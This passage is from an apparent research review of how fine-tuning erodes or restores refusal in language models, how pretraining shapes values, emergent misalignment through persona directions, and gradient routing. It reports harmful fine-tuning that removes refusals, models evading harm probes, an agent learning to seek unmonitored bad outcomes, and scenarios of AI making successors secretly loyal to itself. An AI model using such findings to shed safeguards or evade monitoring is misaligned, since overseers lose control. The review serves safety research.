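If the safe model's margin is 4 and the fine-tuned model's is −2, copying that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to 1 closes 3 of the 6 points between them, an effect of 50 percent. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9 percent at the last layer. Copying from the fine-tuned model into the safe one removed the safe model's preference for refusal.

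The researchers describe the last layer's computation as the main cause of the change, but the 96.9 percent figure cannot establish this. Only the final output step comes after the last layer, so copying the activation there supplies nearly everything that determines the next word. The effect would be close to 100 percent wherever in the network the two models had diverged. The gradual increase with depth is better evidence, because if the damage were complete by the middle of the network and the later layers were unchanged, copying a middle layer's activation should already restore most of the margin. Researchers could test whether the last layer's own weights are responsible by transplanting those weights instead of the activations.

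Other evidence points to earlier layers. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* examined a Llama 2 chat model that others had fine-tuned on medical text. After fine-tuning, attention and the MLP at layer 13 together wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction. Almost none of this loss came from that layer's own weights, so nearly all of it must have come from earlier layers. But the weaker signal was still enough for many requests. The model refused all 100 plain requests in a general safety test, although it answered 29 percent of harmful medical ones. It had also been fine-tuned on far more than 100 examples. Both accounts could be true if long training weakens the signal in earlier layers and short training changes how the last layers use it.

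### Whether the model still represents harm

Whether knowledge of harm survives fine-tuning must be tested separately from whether a preference for refusal words survives. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models then complied, but the internal harm signal at the end of the instruction hardly changed, and a detector built on this signal still worked after such attacks. This is the best support for the view that fine-tuning breaks the link between knowledge of harm and refusal but leaves the knowledge in place.

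*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) later qualified this by studying harmful fine-tuning for code generation in five models. The probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and directions related to harmfulness rotated by 54.4 degrees on average. This rotation is large, but it leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the old and new directions, so harmful requests may remain easy to recognise along the old direction. A representation can also move without losing information. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, training against a fixed harm probe shifted the models' activations across the probe's boundary, which let them evade it, but harm remained linearly readable.

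*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways the link between harmful requests and refusal can break. The activations for harmful requests may drift away from the region of activation space that triggers refusal, or the region itself may change. The weaker signal in the medical model looks like the first. In MoE models, the routing drift that accompanies a loss of refusals could be part of either.

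The loss of safety after further fine-tuning suggests that a model's knowledge of harm is more robust than its tendency to act on that knowledge. We would expect this if safety training reused knowledge from pretraining and added only a weak connection between it and the model's behavior. The same pattern appears outside safety training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained on a series of tasks often keep the knowledge an old task needs and lose only the ability to apply it.

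### Conflicting gradients

A rival explanation is that a few training examples cause the loss of refusals. On this view, even a harmless dataset contains some examples whose answers the model can't learn without weight changes that also make refusals less likely. Removing those examples should protect the model. The loss of refusals would then depend mainly on the data and would be little evidence of a fragile pathway.

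Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama. They ranked Alpaca examples with two published methods and trained the model on the 100 that conflicted least. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Random 100 | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released instruct model | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63% | 55% | 71% |

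Choosing low-conflict examples usually reduced the damage, by up to 29 percentage points, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. In one case, the low-conflict set did more damage than the random one. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce safety even without a few bad examples in the data, though such examples can make the loss worse.

The result does not rule out conflict that develops during training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety and later bend towards them. With g as the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H as its matrix of second derivatives, both at the starting weights, the change after a short training time t is

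change in weights ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Even if g has no component along a safety-sensitive direction, Hg may have one.

Suppose that weight x has no effect on refusal, weight y has a strong one, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At x = y = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only x and fine-tuning seems not to conflict with refusal. Once x has grown, y starts to move too, because its gradient is −x. Early in training, after time t, x is about t and y is about ½t². The damage to refusal is proportional to y², and therefore to t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If training had moved y from the start, doubling the time would multiply the damage by only 4.

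The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Springer and colleagues considered Hg to require too much computation, so they measured how far the final weight changes overlapped with the Fisher matrix for safe answers. In two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, full fine-tuning on data that made the models more harmful generally produced more overlap. One Alpaca subset was an exception, and with LoRA the overlap did not clearly predict harm. The damage also varied greatly between datasets, so an explanation based on the network's geometry must also account for the data.

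LoRA delayed the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. After 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues measured attack success rates of 2 to 25 percent in the three Llama models trained with LoRA, and 60 to 86 percent under full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates in the LoRA models reached 31 to 59 percent. This fits the idea that small changes built up gradually better than the idea that a few unusual examples caused the loss.

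### Restoring refusal

Training on safety examples restores refusal almost as easily as further fine-tuning removes it. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to zero with 10 safety examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, they did so with 50. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one carefully chosen example to restore refusal in open models. The table gives their attack success rates.

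| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The models kept nearly all the accuracy they had gained on harmless tasks. Like the finding that ten examples were enough for reasoning models, this suggests the models could already recognise harm. Mistral and Qwen also returned to roughly their earlier levels rather than to zero, which suggests the example mostly reactivated an earlier behaviour.

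Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the structure of the gradient. The 20 strongest directions of the gradient from one safety example held 86 to 95 percent of its squared size and overlapped heavily with those from a whole set of safety examples, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction as many refusals. But the choice of example still mattered in Llama 2, where a refusal of a general request restored safety almost completely, while a refusal about malware left attack success at 16.4 percent.

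Training on a few refusals might also work by making the model more likely to refuse any request, as training on refusals alone did in earlier experiments. The model's preserved accuracy on mathematics and database queries is evidence against an extreme version of this effect, but harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a stricter test.

Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without changing any weights, by starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In Llama, this cut attack success from 86 to 35 percent in the version trained on 256 safety examples and from 60 to 2 percent in the version trained on 10,000. They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must have remained in the model. But the phrase does supply the decision to refuse, and any competent language model tends to continue an apology as an apology. The stronger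 evidence is that the phrase worked much better after more safety training, so part of what survived probably came from that training rather than from pretraining.

The repair proposed in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* edits the weights directly. It takes the refusal direction r from the chat model before the further fine-tuning and changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

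W′ = W + αrrᵀW̃

Here W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input x, rᵀW̃x measures how much W̃ already writes along r, and the edit amplifies this output. If the fine-tuned model wrote nothing along r, the edit would do nothing. The edit's success is therefore better evidence of a surviving signal than the success of ordinary steering, which adds the same vector whatever the model contains.

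The edit worked best in a Gemma 2 9B model fine-tuned on financial text. Attack success fell from 21 percent to zero on plain harmful requests and from 72 to 7 percent on harmful financial ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on finance, the edit left the success rate of one kind of attack unchanged at 29 percent.

The repair also had to be made at a different layer, because the layer where the refusal direction was most effective shifted from 14 to 12 or 13 in the Llama 2 models and from 31 to 21 in a medical version of Gemma 2. In the medical Llama 2 model, a simpler form of the edit reduced the success of one attack from 31 to 20 percent at the old layer and to 4 percent at the new one, so the old direction was still usable. The ten-layer shift in Gemma may overstate the change, because the method identifies only the best layer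 and several others could have been nearly as good.

These models recover refusal easily, so something useful for it survived the further fine-tuning. It could have come from pretraining or from the safety training that all these models had already received. A model that never learned to refuse might also learn quickly if pretraining had taught it to recognise harm. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* includes such models, as well as models whose refusal mechanism the researchers had removed, but it trains them with harm probes rather than a few example refusals.

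The early experiments on small artificial models, in which fine-tuning left an old skill intact beneath a wrapper, compared a model regaining a skill with one learning it for the first time. The same control is needed for refusal. Researchers could fine-tune a base model and a safety-trained version of it on the same harmless data, then train both on the same few examples of refusal. If both reached the same refusal rate after equally few examples, without refusing harmless requests more often, pretraining would probably have supplied most of what recovery uses. If the safety-trained version learned much faster, the difference would measure what its earlier safety training had left behind.

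## Do broader values, beyond refusal, follow what pretraining left behind?

Refusal is narrow and easy to recognise. A model's priorities and character are harder to measure, because a model can rank freedom above friendship or give reckless advice without refusing anything.

Pretraining could influence which broader values a model has after fine-tuning even if fine-tuning stored them somewhere new. The reuse hypothesis is a separate claim, that fine-tuning stores those values in parts of the model that pretraining had already specialized. Suppose one number measures how strongly a model prefers freedom over love, and fine-tuning moves it halfway towards 0. A model that starts at 2 ends at 1, and a model that starts at −2 ends at −1. The starting point still matters, but we can't tell from these numbers which weights changed. Behaviour alone can therefore provide evidence that pretraining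 influenced a model's values, but testing the reuse hypothesis requires finding where they are stored.

### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a language model retrained to score answers instead of writing them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

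They then checked how highly each model ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships with others. Half of the 54 questions were about the best thing and half were about the worst.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did for the best thing, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. Familiarity alone would not explain this, because it would have raised the rank of agency words in both cases. The differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Llama-based models still placed more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

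These reward models had different developers and training data, so the team also examined the language models underneath. The same split appeared in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the instruct and the pretrained versions. To find the words on which two models differ most, the team used the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the score is −0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger difference in logarithms, but its score is only about 0.000003, because neither model would ever produce it. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest of any word. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma instruct models, which ranged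 from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

To test how long the bias lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruct versions of the two small models, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference, and even that many did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. A Llama and Gemma pair from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases too.

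The controlled training began from instruct models, which Google and Meta had already fine-tuned in different ways, so it does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The split between the pretrained versions is evidence that the bias predates that fine-tuning. The study supports a claim about influence but not about where values are stored, because it measured only scores and probabilities and did not look for the bias in any part of the network. It also cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data, because Llama and Gemma differ in both.

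### Changing only the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four base models that had the same architecture and differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

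The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on a textbook |
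|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article scenarios, so the fall from 45 to 9 percent could partly reflect training on similar situations. But the fall was just as large in the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents. The harmful effect of the documents about misaligned AI did not carry over to the textbook scenarios.

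All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of the article scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained with added documents about aligned AI. But the model pretrained with added documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a base model's tendencies are an unreliable guide to its values after fine-tuning.

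The timing of the documents made little difference. The rate after post-training was 15.2 percent when the researchers added the documents about aligned AI only in the last 1 percent of base training, and 13.2 percent when the documents appeared throughout. A value can therefore come from pretraining text without forming early in training.

This is the best evidence here that pretraining data causes differences in later values. Its main weaknesses are that each condition had only one training run and that choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The team did not look for the effect inside the networks, but it released the models. Because they share an architecture, other researchers could transplant weights between them to find where the difference is located.

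### Olmo's values after pretraining

Later training can also change a model's priorities considerably. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through post-training. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training.

The researchers could largely predict how preference training would change the model's values without doing any training. For each pair of answers in the preference data, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, then took the dot product of the difference with a direction representing each value. If the difference is (2, −1), a value with direction (1, 0) scores 2 and a value with direction (0, 1) scores −1, so training on this pair should favour the first value over the second. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman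 correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean they ranked the values identically.

But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and they think their method mainly detected this. A test of broad values can easily end up measuring refusal instead. If the test counts declining to copy out a novel as respect for intellectual property, a model that refuses less will score lower on that value and on every other value measured this way.

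The value directions carried information about the effect of the preference data, which fits the reuse hypothesis. But they may not come from pretraining, because supervised fine-tuning came before preference training and could have created or changed them.

### Character traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested the pretrained origin of such directions more directly in the same model family. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), they extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Instead of instructing the base model, the researchers described a character, such as an Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the description. They subtracted the mean activation for the opposite character to get a vector v, and then steered the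 model with

h ← h + cμv/|v|

Here h is the activation at one layer, and μ is the typical length of activations at that layer. With c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation at every checkpoint.

Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works on a model that already writes coherent text. The vector for evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished instruct model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions instead of building them.

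The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretrained ones, so the directions kept changing for much of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, results were similar for most traits, but vectors for the evil trait from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the instruct version.

These results are stronger evidence for reuse than the refusal results in the same model, whose base version contained only a weak precursor of the final refusal direction. Still, the experiments only added these directions, and showing that the instruct model relies on them would require an ablation.

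Preference training made the Olmo model harder to steer towards evil, although Sun and colleagues found that safety-related values fell at the same stage. Both findings can be true because the two studies measured different things. A model can become more willing to comply with users while also becoming harder to push into open malice.

### Broad misalignment from a small adapter

Emergent misalignment lets researchers watch a broad change in a model's character as it happens. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course.

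Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 with a much simpler design. They trained models as small as 0.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Their smallest intervention trained only a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, the same kind of update that can teach a reasoning model to refuse. Some of their models with 14 billion or more parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers were coherent.

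In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues compared the activations of models fine-tuned separately on such datasets. The directions associated with misalignment were similar across models, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. So a very small update is enough to cause misalignment, and different kinds of bad advice produce much the same internal change. A natural explanation is that the starting model already represents a reckless or malicious character, and the adapter only needs to switch it on.

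Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that character in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then found the features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice and steered the model with each. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

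The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training cannot alone explain it. It appeared under reinforcement learning too, where the model received only a score for each bad answer. A score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has. They did not compare pretraining checkpoints, and inferred the feature's origin from the text that activates it.

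*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. Fine-tuning on human-written documents related to these features did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. Whether fine-tuning activates the persona evidently depends on the form of the training answers as well as their topic.

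Findings about emergent misalignment may also not apply to ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow training shifts a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated web text, enough to reveal what the training was about. Mixing pretraining text into the training data removed most of this shift. Studying narrowly trained models could therefore make a change of character look simpler and easier to locate than it usually is.

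### Blocking the persona during training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest causal test of reuse. Nadaf first extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any narrow training. To do this, Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. The directions from four subjects had an overlap score of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

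Nadaf then tested these directions in several ways. The table gives the share of answers that were broadly misaligned.

| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona directions from activations throughout narrow training | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions instead | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Add the persona directions to the original model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% |
| Prevent weight updates along the persona directions | 26.7% | 26.6% |

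The persona directions were necessary in the activations, but blocking them in the weight updates made no difference (last row). One possible reason is that a layer can write along some other direction that later layers turn into the persona directions. The weight test also trained fewer matrices than the activation tests did, so the rows are not exactly comparable. The result matters for locating a value because fine-tuning may act through a representation that already exists while changing weights elsewhere.

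Removing the directions during training also eliminated the narrow bad advice the model was being trained to give, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, not just a route from narrow to broad misalignment. Removing them after training cut misalignment by only 36 percent, so the misalignment partly uses other routes or is harder to suppress once the model has learned it.

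Nadaf started from an instruct model and leaves open whether pretraining or post-training created the persona directions. The early persona vectors in Olmo make it plausible that pretraining did, but they come from a different model and extraction method. Repeating Nadaf's experiment with directions from the Qwen base model would largely settle the question.

### Predicting misalignment before it appears

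*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of emergent misalignment that predict similar behaviour. Narrow training might erode earlier alignment training, so the model drifts back towards its unaligned base, or it might amplify a particular direction, such as a malicious persona.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained base models, question by question. On the two larger sets of test questions, most of the misaligned models' harmlessness scores differed significantly from the base model's. The correlation between the misaligned and base models' scores was about 0.3, so one explains about 9 percent of the variation in the other. This counts against the simplest form of erosion, in which the misaligned model would behave like its base model again,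 but partial erosion is still possible.

Activations were more informative than the base model's behaviour. The researchers recorded the pretrained and instruct models' activations on each question before any narrow training, then fitted a regression to predict how well-aligned the answers would be afterwards. On held-out questions, the regression explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. Both models' activations were predictive, so at least some of the useful information was present after pretraining.

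The prediction could still rest on topic alone. Questions about money or weapons may invite harmful answers from any misaligned model, and activations identify a question's topic. That would be enough to predict scores even if fine-tuning stored the new character in entirely new parts of the model. The result is therefore better evidence about pretraining's influence than about where the character is stored. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the starting model alone determined the scores, every narrow dataset would produce the same ones, which did not happen.

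### Do shared attention heads do the same work?

If narrow training on different subjects activates one existing persona, it should rely on some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations at a later layer towards misalignment.

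Of the 368 heads tested, three were among the top five in every fine-tuned model. If each model's top five were drawn at random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to appear in the top five of all three models. This comparison exaggerates how remarkable the overlap is, because some heads affect the later layer more than others regardless of training. All three misalignment directions also came from the same set of answers, which the medical model had written.

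A high rank on this measure does not prove that a head causes bad answers, so the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to nine test questions, each asked 16 times.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
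| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although they explain less of it in the medical model. To test whether the three shared heads have the same function across the fine-tuned models, Haseeb and Tahir swapped the heads' outputs between models and measured the preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. In the financial model, this preference averaged 0.013. Replacing the three heads' outputs with the original model's lowered it to −0.107. Using the medical model's outputs instead gave −0.037, which recovers about 58 percent of the drop.

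Across the six possible swaps, average recovery ranged from 59 to 119 percent, but recovery on single questions ranged from 2 to 273 percent. Every swap shifted the preference in the expected direction on every measurable question. The heads have similar effects and can partly substitute for one another, but these results don't show that they perform the same computation. The swaps tested preferences between fixed answers, not the answers the models write themselves.

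As in the box-tracking experiments, the weights that changed may lie in earlier layers. The researchers did not test what these heads did in the pretrained model either. Their results show that separate fine-tunes of one model converge on the same heads, as the reuse hypothesis predicts. Confirming reuse would require showing that the heads already helped the base model represent reckless or malicious speakers.

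### Architecture or data?

Data is the more likely cause of differences in which values a model ends up with. When Tice and colleagues changed only the text, the rate of misaligned choices shifted by 36 percentage points. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a related effect in an artificial setting. On the hardest task, narrow misalignment spread further in models that had seen more misaligned responses in pretraining, with the misalignment rate in other domains rising from about 7 to 15 percent. On the easiest task, that rate stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

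The reward model results are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it. The split between freedom and love held across Llama and Gemma models of very different sizes, so the number or width of layers probably didn't cause it. Some other feature of each family's architecture could still contribute, because no experiment in this section varied architecture while keeping the text fixed.

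The evidence about where values are stored is narrower. Olmo 3, Apertus-8B, the Qwen2.5 models and Tice and colleagues' models are all dense transformers, so the persona directions and shared heads may not have close counterparts in MoE models. Researchers could adapt the cross-topic test proposed earlier for refusal by training a dense model and an MoE model on the same bad medical advice and comparing how far the misalignment spreads to other subjects, such as money.

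## Can developers choose a location before pretraining begins?

In the studies so far, researchers looked for a behaviour's location only after training. A developer could instead reserve part of a network before pretraining and let chosen data update only that part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method for this in *Gradient Routing*. The developer labels some of the training data, chooses which parameters the data with each label can update, and blocks that data's gradients to the rest. After training, the developer can keep the reserved part or delete it.

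In an MoE model, the router already confines each token's gradient to a few experts, but the choice of experts is learned during training. With gradient routing, the developer uses labels to choose which part of the network learns from which text. Gradient routing restricts only which parameters are updated, so the reserved part and the rest of the network both contribute as usual when the model predicts labelled text.

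### One training step with a reserved block

Suppose a layer's output for a sentence about viruses is the sum of a general weight G and a reserved weight R, each multiplied by an input of 1. G is 0.5 and R is 0.1, so the output is 0.6, but the correct output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary step adds 0.2 to both weights, while a routed step adds 0.2 only to R.

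| | G | R | Output | Output after deleting R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| After a routed step | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The ordinary step leaves part of the lesson in G, so deleting R doesn't remove that part. The routed step leaves none of the lesson in G, but the model still outputs 0.5 after the deletion because G had already learned that much from other text.

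More routed steps bring R close to 0.5 and the error close to zero. An unlabelled sentence about viruses then produces almost no gradient for either weight, so G learns almost nothing from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it could make routing useful even when many labels are missing. Absorption works only if R takes part in the prediction. With R switched off, the output would be 0.5 and G would learn the rest. Cloud and colleagues say this is why DEMix, an older design that runs one subject's expert at a time, failed when they left some of the data unlabelled.

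### From digits to an agent's goals

In their simplest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving digits out of the training data would not have separated them this well, because a network trained on only one of the two sets learned a code that could also be used to reconstruct the other set well.

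The researchers then applied the method to language models. In one model, they routed the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same entry. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words and word fragments about virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially damaged general ability more than virology ability. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the routed words and fragments from the calculation lowered the virology increase only to 0.17, which suggests that the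 neurons held more than vocabulary.

A small reinforcement learning experiment comes closest to localizing values, because it localized what an agent pursues. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, one holding a diamond and another a ghost. The researchers want it to reach the diamond, but in many episodes they cannot tell which of the two it reached, and the agent can see which squares they are monitoring. Its network has two experts and a gate that mixes their outputs. When a monitored episode ends at the diamond, the diamond expert learns from it but the ghost expert does not, and the gate learns to favour the diamond expert. Monitored episodes that end at the ghost train the ghost expert in the same way, and unmonitored episodes update the whole network.

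Ordinary training with a penalty for reaching a monitored ghost taught the agent to avoid monitored ghosts and seek nearby unmonitored ones. With routing, the researchers could use the diamond expert alone after training. At 5 percent monitoring, this expert did about as well as the other methods did at 30 percent, and it had some success even at 1 percent.

This is a very easy case for localizing a goal, because each goal is a distinct square with an unambiguous label and the diamond expert can steer the agent around the grid by itself. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a model will not always behave coherently after part of it is deleted.

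### Masking weights instead of activations

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations, which has two side effects. Earlier layers receive no error signal through a blocked activation, so they learn as if it had no effect on the answer. The down-projection weights that read from a blocked neuron also still update, because their gradient depends on the neuron's value and the error signal from later layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with selective gradient masking, which computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients for the general weights to zero just before the optimizer updates the weights.

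In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons, and treated the training text in three ways:

| Text | Reserved weights | General weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | learn | frozen |
| A sample labelled as other subjects | switched off | learn |
| Everything else | learn | learn |

The middle row trains the general weights to work without the reserved block, so that deleting it later does less damage.

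Shilov and colleagues tested how well this works when labels are missing by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved block, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

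Absorption probably explains why so little Spanish leaked into the general weights. Even with masking off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than in the general ones. But gradients in the general weights were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, so gradient size alone does not explain the small leak.

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues targeted biology in 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They compared masking with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on general topics, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Masking also reduced general performance by about as much as losing 5 percent of the training compute would.

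They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they included RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal representations of the target subject.

| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
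| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking made the knowledge about as hard to regain as if the model had never trained on it. Some of this resistance may reflect the masked model's slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that had the same general loss, its later relearning resembled that of the model trained without biology articles.

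Developers probably have to start masking early in pretraining. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six similar models on Wikipedia, applying masking during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of steps. The internal representations of biology and other subjects separated clearly only when masking covered at least the last 60 percent of training. This fits the wider finding that late training mostly works with structure that already exists. The experiment does not show that deletion would fail after a late start, because the researchers never deleted the reserved block.

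### Modules without a router

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a few small MLPs beside the main MLP in every layer, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is module i and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core MLP is always on. The sum resembles that of an MoE layer, but in GRAM the label of the training data sets the switches instead of a router, and after training the developer sets them for each group of users.

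The training rules depend on the type of batch:

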